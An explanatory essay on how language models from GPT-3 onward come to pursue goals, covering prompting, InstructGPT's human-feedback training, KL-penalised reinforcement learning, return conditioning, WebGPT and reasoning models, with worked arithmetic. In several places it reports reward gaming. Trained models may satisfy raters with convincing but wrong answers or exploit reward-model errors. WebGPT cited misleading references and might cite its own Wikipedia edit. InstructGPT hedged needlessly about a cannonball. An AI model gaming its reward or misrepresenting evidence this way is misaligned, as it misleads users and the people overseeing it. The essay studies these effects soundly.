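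Arithmetic is hard to place on this spectrum. OpenAI's prompts contained fifty solved sums, but anyone who can add needs only one or two to see what to do. An invented operation would make a better test. Suppose a prompt gives 3 ◇ 4 = 10, 5 ◇ 1 = 11 and 2 ◇ 2 = 6, and the hidden rule is to double the first number and add the second. A model that can only look up familiar operations should do badly on 4 ◇ 3 (the answer is 11). A model that did well with many such rules would be working them out from the examples. Reynolds and McDonell could reply that it had only located a general skill of working out rules, but the remaining disagreement would be mostly about the word "learning".

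A prompt can probably set GPT-3 a goal that appears nowhere in its training text, as long as the goal combines things it learned in training. An unfamiliar goal that also requires an unfamiliar skill is much harder to convey, since a few dozen examples are rarely enough to teach the skill.

### Where prompting falls short

Because GPT-3 continues a document, a request works only if the answer is likely to follow it. The words "Translate this sentence into English" might appear in an email to a translator, but they might also appear in a worksheet, where the next line is another exercise. Reynolds and McDonell point out that GPT-3's probabilities cover all the ways people might continue a text. A good prompt therefore has to make the wanted continuation likely and the unwanted ones unlikely.

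This can make plain instructions unreliable. In one of their examples, a user wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out the user's mistakes. If the prompt lists these wishes, GPT-3 may write a comic dialogue in which it always tells the user they are wrong and grows increasingly exasperated. They recommend setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student instead, because readers already expect a teacher to behave this way. The user then gets help by describing a helpful character, which broadly fits the imitation view.

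The examples, the new case and the answer must all fit into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. If each example takes 150 tokens, there is room for about a dozen. If the task is to edit a 1,000-word report, even one example is too long, because the original and edited versions together take more than 2,600 tokens. The user also has to include the examples in every request, because GPT-3 keeps nothing from earlier requests.

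Results also depend on the prompt's wording and the order of its examples, because every detail of a prompt is evidence about what kind of document it is. In the translation tests, changing only the wording raised the score from 18.7 to 33.3. Order can matter because GPT-3 processes the examples as one continuous text, not as separate lessons. If a prompt labels five film reviews as positive and the next five as negative, the label GPT-3 gives the eleventh may depend on the pattern of earlier labels as well as on the review.

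Even a clear request gets the typical answer, which may not be the best one GPT-3 could give. nost compares GPT-3 to a student who takes a maths test by playing a character of unknown ability. After one careless slip, the student stays consistent by repeating the mistake. Typical text also leaves out a lot of reasoning. An answer key, for example, often gives only the result. GPT-3 has trouble with problems that require a lot of unstated reasoning between one word and the next, so Reynolds and McDonell suggest prompts that make it write out the steps before it gives a verdict.

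### A system that is not trying to help

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that GPT-3's usefulness depends both on how well it predicts text and on whether the user can find a prompt for which a good prediction is also what the user wants. For example, GPT-3 could add small numbers, but it often needed a few solved sums in the prompt first, whereas a helpful person who understood the question would just answer it.

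In 2020, Wentworth thought GPT-3's limited abilities were still the bigger obstacle. Larger models would predict better, but better prediction alone would not make them try to do what users wanted. Wentworth's example was a design for a cheap fusion generator. Many people have written up supposed designs, but they are usually cranks, so a more accurate predictor would imitate a crank more accurately. A user could instead prompt the model with encyclopedia entries on how motors, antennas and pumps work, followed by the heading "Fusion generator". The model might then write a real design or science fiction, depending on which is more likely to appear in such a text.

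One critic replied that OpenAI could probably solve this with a few months of work on how people interact with the model. This was a good forecast for everyday requests. By January 2021, OpenAI was already offering customers an early model that it had trained to follow instructions. But the fusion example is harder to solve this way, because the people who write or rate the training replies would need to recognise a good design, and a model could learn to satisfy them with one that merely looks convincing.

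If GPT-3 is not trying to show what it can do, a failed prompt does not prove that it lacks an ability. nost contrasts GPT-3 with a mouse in a maze, which has a reason to find its way to the end if a researcher puts food there. GPT-3 has no such reason to show a skill. Predicting an ignorant writer's text well can even require it to leave out what it knows. When a larger model scores better, it may have become better at the task, better at guessing which task the experimenter intended, or both.

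nost's alternative is to train a model, or a small addition to it, on the task itself, so that the training signal makes clear what the experimenter wants. Most of GPT-3's few-shot scores were only about as good as those of BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller, after ordinary training on each task. Either the extra size had added surprisingly little, or prompting was hiding much of what GPT-3 could do. Binz and Schulz found a similar gap in LLaMA 65B, which explored slot machines as people do only after they had trained a new output layer on human choices.

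This rule has limits, since it could excuse any failure. If many different prompts fail, and training on the task fails too, the ability is probably missing. Success can also mislead, because someone who tries forty prompts and keeps the one that works has used their own knowledge of the right answer to choose it. nost says such a test measures a person and a machine working together.

The rule is a weaker defense of the claim that GPT-3 is goal-directed, because that depends on how fully GPT-3 uses the abilities it has. Suppose a prompt makes Nora's nine o'clock deadline clear, and GPT-3 can read a timetable but has her miss the train because that makes a livelier story. Its failure to use that ability is then evidence that it isn't pursuing the goal.

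### How OpenAI trained a model to take requests

Brown and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that people should perhaps see a useful assistant as acting towards goals, not only predicting text. They proposed learning the training objective from people and using reinforcement learning. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tried both when they trained InstructGPT, a group of GPT-3 models, in several stages (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

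In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good replies to requests, and GPT-3 was trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with such replies. Many of the prompts came from customers, but the contractors had to write the earliest ones because users of the original GPT-3 rarely phrased their prompts as instructions. This stage still trained the model to predict text, but now a helpful reply followed every request in that text.

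The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine replies gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, each with a preferred reply. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score. The difference between two scores determines how likely the reward model thinks it is that a person would prefer one reply to the other:

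P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose a user asks for a three-line apology to a neighbour. Reply A is three lines long and scores 1.5, while reply B fills half a page and scores 0.5. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training adjusts the model more, to bring the two scores closer together or reverse their order.

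The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model that had trained on demonstrations received about 31,000 prompts without human replies. It wrote its own replies, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the way it wrote after the demonstrations. If β is the strength of the penalty, the quantity to increase was

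score − β × log(probability of the reply now / probability before this stage).

If β is 0.1, for example, a reply that scores 1.5 but has become twenty times as likely as before counts as 1.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.2. Without such a penalty, the model might learn to produce strange replies that the reward model rates highly but people would not. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because InstructGPT otherwise did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests.

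Ouyang and colleagues describe this last stage as a bandit problem, in which the model sees a prompt, writes one reply and receives a score, and then the episode ends. Butlin's reservation about chatbots trained on single prompts therefore applies to InstructGPT.

### A frog that never reached Greece

The researchers asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, including one about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods and another about a child whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. InstructGPT wrote the story, beginning with a lost and exhausted frog whose only goal was to get to ancient Greece.

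GPT-3's answer is sensible as a continuation of a document, since a list of writing exercises could easily begin with the frog. It also continued a question about a piece of code with four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the difference, but they did not pick the outputs. They also report that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so the failure they printed does not show that it was unable to.

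Prompting GPT-3 better reduced InstructGPT's advantage but did not remove it. Contractors comparing replies to the same customer requests preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. To make the comparison fairer, two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best text to put before every request. The winning text included examples of instructions and replies. When GPT-3 had this text, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had produced some.

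They also preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The small model did not necessarily know more, and on a test of common misconceptions it did slightly worse than an untuned model of its own size. But a simple reply that attempts the task is often more useful than a fluent continuation that does not. For these users, getting a small model to attempt what they asked evidently helped more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

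The training also made InstructGPT more obedient in ways that OpenAI did not want. When the researchers asked for toxic text, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. It also accepted false assumptions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state.

### What the training added

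OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests thinking of instruction tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt. It argues that the tuning was too small to teach much, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. InstructGPT, the tuned model, could also sometimes follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of its extra training data was in English and very little was code. It had apparently picked up something general about responding to requests and could combine this with what GPT-3 had already learned.

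Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) later tested whether base models need the extra training at all. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, they had tuned models write replies and checked how likely each token was under the corresponding base model. At most points, both models ranked the same token first. They differed mainly in style, such as phrases that open or connect parts of a reply, and in safety warnings.

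URIAL is a method for getting the same style with a prompt alone. It puts a short description of a helpful assistant and three carefully written examples before every question. The examples are always the same, so they cannot teach the model anything about a particular question. In the paper's tests, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat some of the tuned versions.

URIAL does not show that davinci would have done equally well with the right three examples, because both its prompt and its base models differed from those in the competition run by OpenAI's researchers. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues used models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, which came out in 2023. Those models' training text could have included many conversations with AI assistants, whereas GPT-3's web data stopped in 2019. A prompt about a helpful AI assistant may therefore have described something familiar to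 the newer models, while GPT-3 had to put the character together from stories and customer-service pages.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that URIAL still did worse than instruction tuning on a widely used test of chatbots, especially with more capable base models. Adding more well-chosen examples narrowed the gap. The settings for sampling the next token also made a large difference, so a base model's apparent helpfulness depends partly on the software around it.

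Very crude forms of training can produce much of the same behaviour. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues trained base models on replies without the instructions, and the models began to follow instructions. Models trained on a narrow task, such as writing poems, also responded properly to unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe. The researchers also got a base model to follow instructions without changing its weights, by adjusting its output probabilities with three simple rules that gradually made it more likely to stop, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of fifteen words by fixed amounts.

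The rules contain no information about recipes, so the base model must already have linked requests to suitable replies. OpenAI's word "unlock" therefore seems largely right for the ability to follow ordinary instructions. Studies from 2026 suggest the same for character traits, since the patterns that control them in an assistant form early in training on text.

But tuning can also give a model new tendencies. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. They suspect that the contractors rewarded caution, as instructed, and that the reward model learned to do the same. Tuning had a stranger effect on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike its base model, it came to expect a coin toss to go the way it preferred.

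When a user wants a plan for Nora's trip to the station, instruction tuning mainly changes what the user has to write. Given the line "Plan how Nora can reach the station by nine", a base model may add a second exercise about someone called Peter. To get a plan, the user might have to write the opening of a travel guide or show several finished plans first. A tuned model responds to the same line with a plan. It may be no better than its base model at working out whether a forty-minute walk will get Nora there in time, but the user can now set a goal in almost any conversation just by stating it.

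The plan may not get Nora to the station. InstructGPT's reward model scored replies on how good they looked, and no part of the training checked whether anyone who followed the advice caught a train. A plan that confidently names a bus that no longer runs could score as well as one that works.

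## How choosing by prediction differs from choosing by outcome

Suppose OpenAI could have trained a model on whether its plans worked. The model writes a plan for Nora's morning, someone follows it, and the plan earns 1 point if she reaches the station by nine and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose also that 10% of the plans people write for mornings like hers would work, and that the base model writes plans just like theirs. More training on prediction would leave the model's success rate at 10%, while training on outcomes would raise it by a calculable amount.

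### Two ways to score a model

Training on prediction scores a model on text that already exists. If the model gives probability p to the token that came next, its penalty is −log p, called log loss. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

the average of −log p over all the tokens in the recorded text.

Let q be the total probability that the model gives to plans that work. Since 10% of the recorded plans work, q affects the average penalty through the expression

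−0.1 log q − 0.9 log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.33 when q is 0.1, 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 2.08 when q is 0.9. A model that wrote working plans nine times in ten would therefore be a poor predictor of these records. The penalty is lowest when q is exactly 0.1, so the best predictor writes plans that fail as often as those of the people it learned from.

Outcome training scores a model on its own episodes. It adjusts the weights to maximise

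the average reward over the episodes that the model produces.

In Nora's case the average reward is simply q, and it is highest when every plan works.

Maximising only reward leads to what *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls distribution collapse. If one reply scores higher than all others, the best possible model writes that reply every time, even if the reward captures perfectly what people want. When rewards are only 0 or 1, many models share the highest score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a model that always writes the same working plan then scores the same as one that can write every kind of working plan.

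### The price of moving away

Developers usually counter this with the kind of penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The average of log(new probability / old probability) over the model's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from where it started. The objective becomes the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalizes the same movement more heavily.

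The best possible model under this objective follows a simple rule. It takes each reply's old probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of all the multiplied probabilities. For Nora's plans, a failure has reward 0 and keeps its weight, since exp(0) = 1. With β = 0.5, a success counts exp(2) ≈ 7.39 times as much as before, so the share of successes becomes

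(0.1 × 7.39) / (0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9) ≈ 0.45.

| Training | Multiplier for a working plan | Share of plans that work |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 1 | 10% |
| Outcomes, β = 0.5 | 7.39 | 45% |
| Outcomes, β = 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% |
| Outcomes, β = 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.96% |

With β = 0.5, the objective is 0.10 if the model doesn't change and 0.25 if 45% of its plans work. If it wrote only working plans, the objective would fall to −0.15, because the penalty would outweigh the extra reward. The rule also preserves the proportions among plans with the same reward. If the original 10% was 6% bicycle plans and 4% taxi plans, those shares become 27% and 18%.

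A model writes one token at a time, so the change has to appear in single words too. Suppose 80% of the base model's plans start with the bus and 20% with the bicycle, and that 5% of the bus plans and 30% of the bicycle plans work. In total 4% + 6% = 10% work, as before. With β = 0.25, the bus plans have a combined weight of 0.04 × 54.6 + 0.76 = 2.94, and the bicycle plans 0.06 × 54.6 + 0.14 = 3.42. The probability of starting with the bicycle rises from 0.20 to

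3.42 / (2.94 + 3.42) ≈ 0.54.

The word "bicycle" became more likely because of what tends to follow it, although the word itself earned no reward. This dependence on what follows is much of what Butlin requires of a system with goals.

Korbak and colleagues nevertheless argue that this kind of training is closer to prediction than it looks. They read the rule as Bayes' theorem, with the base model as the prior belief and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes it the same way. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the rule leads to the base model with its failures removed. You could get the same plans by sampling the base model repeatedly and discarding those that fail, which would take ten tries per working plan on average. On this reading, the trained model predicts what a successful planner would have written.

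That is mathematically correct, but the rarity of success matters. Suppose only one in a million of the base model's plans worked. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, and 99.8% of the new model's plans would work. Filtering the base model's plans would take about a million tries to find each one that worked. Someone who had to deal with the new model would learn little from its origins in ordinary writing, even though its output could still be called a prediction about an extraordinarily lucky or skilful writer. The rule also doesn't explain how training would find such a rare plan in order to reward it.

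Real training only approximates the rule because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, nobody can list all of a large model's possible replies to compute the exact answer. The approximate methods developers use can err in a consistent direction. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write three symbols from an alphabet of three, with a reward if the first and last matched. When choosing the last symbol, the model could see only the middle one. Nine of the 27 possible sequences earned the reward, but with β = 0.1 the model wrote 0, 0, 0 97% of the time. Repeating one successful sequence is easier than keeping all nine in their old proportions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings the ideal target is itself too concentrated.

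The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Dymetman cites recent work that recommends dropping the penalty for long chains of reasoning.

### The prize and the frog

A predictor can also misinterpret its own actions, even if it predicts its training data perfectly. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Shaking the foundations* with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that list only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

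Half the records read "box 1, prize", half read "box 2, prize", and none mention a frog. An accurate predictor therefore gives each box a probability of one half of being the one the expert opens. Given the box the expert opened, it predicts a prize with certainty.

When the model chooses, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. The text now contains "box 1", and a prize follows those words in every record that contains them. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It would make the same prediction after picking box 2.

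The mistake is to treat an action as evidence when the reason that made it evidence is missing. If an expert opens box 1, this shows where the prize is, because the prize's location caused the choice:

P(prize in box 1 | expert opened box 1) = 1.

If a coin toss or a random draw picks box 1, the choice shows nothing about the location:

P(prize in box 1 | someone set the choice to box 1) = 1/2.

Statisticians call the first case observing and the second intervening. The model in Binz and Schulz's experiment failed to handle this distinction reliably when it involved finding substance B in a wine cask versus adding it by hand. A system that chooses its own actions should treat what it sees as observations and what it does as interventions, but an ordinary language model receives both as tokens in one text.

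Repeated choices can make the error worse. Ortega and colleagues imagine five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates this expert without knowing which machine is best might start with machine 3 and win nothing. If it treats its pick as the expert's, the pick multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Winning nothing multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The combined effect is

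6 × 1/3 = 2,

so losing on machine 3 doubles the odds in its favour. Had the model ignored its own pick as evidence, the odds would have dropped to a third, as they should.

In one simulated run, a model that made this mistake played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, even though machine 1 was the best. In a second run it mostly played another wrong machine, and in a third it found the best one. In three other runs, the model treated its picks as interventions, tried more machines, and ended up mostly playing the best one. Six short runs only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic holds in general for these machines.

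Language models could make similar mistakes when they invent facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model treats its own guess as evidence for Maxwell in the sentences that follow. Likewise, if a model planning Nora's morning makes up a bus at 8:40 because timetables often contain one, it may build the rest of the plan around that bus.

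### When the error disappears

The error depends on information that the expert had and the model lacks. If the records and the prompt both stated where the prize was, the model would open the right box and correctly expect a prize. Partial information helps too. Suppose a note on the table names the right box 90% of the time, while the expert always knows the truth. An accurate predictor follows the note 90% of the time and goes against it 10% of the time, so it finds the prize with probability

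0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

It still predicts the prize with certainty, but it is now off by 18 percentage points instead of 50. If the note is right 99% of the time, the gap is only about 2 points. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect little trouble when the available text reveals nearly everything that guided the writer. For a base model, this probably covers many ordinary continuations, but fewer cases where the writer relied on information the text leaves out.

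More records of the same kind would not help, since the model already predicts them perfectly. Ortega and colleagues instead propose training in which the model acts, the expert then reveals what they would have done in that situation, and the two are compared. This needs an expert who is available while the model practises. A fixed collection of text generally can't replace the expert, because nobody recorded what the expert would have done after the model's choice.

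*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) groups this problem with a well-known failure in learning to drive from human examples. The dashboard's brake light comes on when the driver brakes for a hazard, and a system that detects the light but not the hazard may learn to brake in response to the light.

### Asking for a good result

A predictor can do better than the average of its training data if someone asks it to predict what happened when things went well. GPT-3's users did this informally when they described a masterful translator in the prompt. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a method now called return conditioning. They took a network with the same design as GPT models and trained it on records of games and simulated robots. Before each action, the record includes the return, which is the total reward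 the player or robot went on to collect. The network learns by ordinary prediction which action follows a given situation and return. To use it, one enters a high target return as if it were already a fact, carries out the predicted action, lowers the target by any reward received, and asks for the next action.

In Chen and colleagues' simplest example, the records come from random walks on a network of points. Each step that doesn't reach the goal scores −1, so a high return means a short route. None of the walks was directed at the goal, but some happened to reach it by a short route. When the researchers asked for the highest possible return, the model put together the shortest paths. On a set of simulated-robot tasks, return conditioning scored 74.7 on average, compared with 46.4 for copying all the recorded behaviour and 63.9 for a leading reinforcement learning method that used the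 same records. Filtering explains much of this gain where data were plentiful. On a subset of the tasks, copying only the best tenth of the records scored 56.7, about the same as return conditioning at 56.1.

The method runs into trouble when results depend on luck. Suppose half the people in the records took a bet that pays 10 dollars one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and half took a sure 5 dollars. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the formula for what a perfect predictor would do:

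P(action | return) = P(action) × P(return | action) / P(return).

Someone who wants as much money as possible asks for the action that precedes 10 dollars. For the bet, the formula gives

0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.

The predictor always takes the bet, which is worth 1 dollar on average, over the sure 5 dollars, because everyone who ended up with 10 dollars had taken the bet. It correctly answers how past winners acted, but the person wanted to know how to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the method favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average.

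Asking for 5 dollars would solve this case, but only someone who knew that 5 was the right number could ask for it. Sometimes no requested result leads to the best choice. Suppose a method can only succeed or fail. A good method succeeds 90% of the time but only a tenth of people use it, while everyone else uses a bad one that succeeds 10% of the time. Successes with each method then make up 9% of all records. A predictor asked for success therefore chooses between the methods evenly and succeeds half the time, although always choosing the good one would succeed 90% of the time. Similarly, a base model asked how people became rich in a year might describe risky bets both because they made some people rich and because many people tried them.

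*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) avoids the problem by changing the labels. Its method groups records by what the player did and labels each group with its average return. In the example, every record of the bet would have the label 1 and every record of the sure payment the label 5, so asking for the highest label gives the better choice. In a gambling game, this method achieved the best possible score of 1.0, while plain return conditioning scored about zero.

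Outcome training avoids the trap more directly, because the model takes the bet many times and receives nothing nine times out of ten. The objective contains the average reward, so the rule uses 1 for the bet and 5 for the sure payment. With β = 1, the sure payment's share rises from 50% to 98%.

Luck matters less while a model is only writing than when a user, a shop or a bus company responds, because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that when actions have fixed effects like this, return conditioning can find the best policy, provided the records contain good enough results and the user asks for the right return.

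### Learning from its own attempts

Even in a game without hidden information, a predictor can choose badly because it expects someone else to make its later moves. Douglas and colleagues describe a game with three rounds, in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and a diamond followed by any heart loses. Suppose a model learns from people who play at random, then receives a request for moves that precede a win. One in eight random players chooses three diamonds and wins. Half start with a heart, and half of those win, which makes one in four. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

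(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3.

The model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. When it starts with a diamond, though, it always chooses two more and wins, because it imitates winners. It starts with a diamond less often only because random players who do so usually fail to choose two more.

The model can now play games itself and be trained to predict the ones it wins. It starts one third of its games with a diamond and wins all of them, and starts the other two thirds with a heart and wins half of them. Both openings produce the same number of wins, so the next version starts with a diamond half the time. Further rounds raise this share to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games with a fixed number of steps, this process leads to an optimal policy, as long as the first version has some chance of playing every move.

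Training a model on its own attempts also corrects its false certainty about the prize. A model that opens boxes at random will find frogs in half of them. If its new training records include these failures, it learns to assign a prize a probability of one half, but it doesn't get better at choosing the right box.

Douglas and colleagues found the same pattern with a padlock of 15 switches. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, but its last five digits changed from game to game and the model couldn't see them. After the model trained on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such, its score on a measure of false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of such training raised the average score of a model asked to win from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first. These were small networks playing simple games,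 and the researchers left full-scale language models to future work. They also suggest that developers might deliberately keep such errors to limit what a powerful system can do.

Repeatedly imitating one's own successes is very close to reinforcement learning. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, considers two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A player who chooses between them at random and then imitates the winning plays once will choose the better machine only 50.5% of the time, up from 50%. But each round of imitation multiplies the odds of choosing it by 0.505/0.495, so after about 110 rounds the player would choose it 90% of the time. Russo proves that if a model makes one small adjustment towards its latest successes and then collects new ones, it is performing REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method.

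This supports Patel's claim that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous more firmly than the one-token game did. Both methods can use the same calculation to make a recorded action more likely. They differ in where the records come from, whether anyone removes the failures, and whether the model's new behaviour produces the next batch. People wrote the records used to train GPT-3, OpenAI didn't select them by whether the writers got what they wanted, and there was no next batch.

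### Goal-seeking that comes with the text

A predictor's choices still depend indirectly on results, because the people it imitates chose their actions with results in mind. The 10% success rate was an assumption about Nora's fellow planners. If the prompt instead describes a careful traveller, and such people catch their trains 90% of the time, an accurate predictor writes a plan that works 90% of the time. Similarly, a network that learns to predict a chess program's moves has to approximate the results of the program's search, even though the network is never rewarded for winning.

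A model trained to predict text also learns to reproduce people's mistakes. Log loss heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to a word that does appear, with a loss of 6.9 for a word given a probability of 0.001. The model therefore has to give some probability to a traveller oversleeping, whereas outcome training can remove that possibility almost entirely.

The sampling software can strengthen or weaken the inherited goal-seeking. Suppose the choice comes down to a single word, and the word that gets Nora to the station has a probability of 0.9. Software that always takes the most likely word, as in most of Binz and Schulz's tests, will choose correctly every time. If a wrong word has a probability of 0.9 instead, the same software will always choose wrongly. The model therefore acts on what is most typical, which helps only when typical behaviour works.

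### What the formulas leave open

The reweighting rule describes the best possible model for the prompts and rewards used in training. It does not determine how the trained model will respond to a prompt unlike those, and adapting to such a prompt is the harder part of pursuing a goal. The formulas also do not determine the size of the self-evidence error in a real language model, because that depends on how much of what guided the writers can be recovered from their text.

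They also describe only how often each output appears, and different processes inside a network can produce the same frequencies. In Nora's case, outcome training raised the probability of starting with the bicycle from 20% to 54%. The network might have learned to work out which route will get her to the station in time, or just that bicycles tend to earn points. Both processes would score the same whenever the bicycle works. To find out which one the network learned, an experimenter would have to give the bicycle a flat tyre and see whether the trained model still starts with it.

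## What training on outcomes added

OpenAI also trained GPT-3 itself on a task with many steps and a score at the end. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model was taught to answer questions by looking things up on the web. In this task an early choice, such as a badly worded search, affects everything that follows.

### GPT-3 with a browser

At each step, a program gives GPT-3 a written summary that includes the question and the part of the web page it has reached. GPT-3 replies with one command. It can search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop browsing. The program carries out the command and writes a new summary. GPT-3 sees only the latest summary and has no other memory of earlier steps. When it stops or runs out of actions, it receives the question and the passages it quoted, and writes an answer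 with references.

Nakano and colleagues say a model trained only on ordinary text could not use this browser, because it would not have learned the command format. A few examples in the prompt might have taught the format, but the examples and a web page would soon have filled GPT-3's 2,048-token window. OpenAI instead trained GPT-3 by imitation, using about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser. GPT-3 learned to predict the commands they used.

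Raters then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and OpenAI used most of them to train a reward model. In the last stage, GPT-3 browsed and answered by itself, and the reward model scored its answer at the end of each episode. Training could now make a search more likely even though it earned no reward itself, because good answers tended to follow it, just as pumping up the tyre became worthwhile in Nora's game. WebGPT therefore meets Butlin's condition for having goals much better than InstructGPT, whose training episodes ended after a single reply.

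Raters preferred the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning to those of the model trained only by imitation 58% of the time, a modest gain over the 50% that would mean no difference.

### Picking the best of 64

OpenAI got more from a simpler method. The imitating model answered each question 64 times, and a program kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers to the imitating model's single attempts 68% of the time. On the scale that the reward model uses, a 58% preference corresponds to a lead of

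log(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32,

and a 68% preference to a lead of 0.75. So selection helped more than twice as much as reinforcement learning, without changing GPT-3's weights. Using both together was hardly better than selection alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sixty-four attempts use far more computation than one. If 5% of a model's answers are excellent, for example, the chance that at least one of 64 is excellent is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. The web is also unpredictable, and a program that compares finished answers can pick one whose searches turned out well, whereas a model making a single attempt has to choose its searches before seeing the results. Reinforcement learning also made the model less varied in its behaviour and more likely to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

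With selection, the largest model's answers beat those of the people who had demonstrated the browser 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally exceed 50%, although a model that copied people without their occasional slips might. This is some evidence that selecting by results can make a system better than the people it learned from. A program outside GPT-3 did the selecting, which also supports the view that the agent is the whole system.

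The system aimed for answers that raters would like. Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to pick references that look convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also imagine a model that can fill in web forms. If it happened to edit Wikipedia and cite its own edit, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior, even though no demonstrator had done it.

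### Solving a problem once or every time

Later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, gained much of their skill from outcome training on maths and programming. In these subjects a program can check whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, so training doesn't need a reward model. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

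One of the most discussed arguments for the second answer comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance that it succeeds within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After outcome training, it solves six of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. Its average success rate on a first attempt has risen from 5% to 54%, but with enough attempts the base model solves more of the problems.

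| Attempts allowed | Base model | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models with up to 32 billion weights. Trained models did better with only a few attempts, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of them than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. In another run, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

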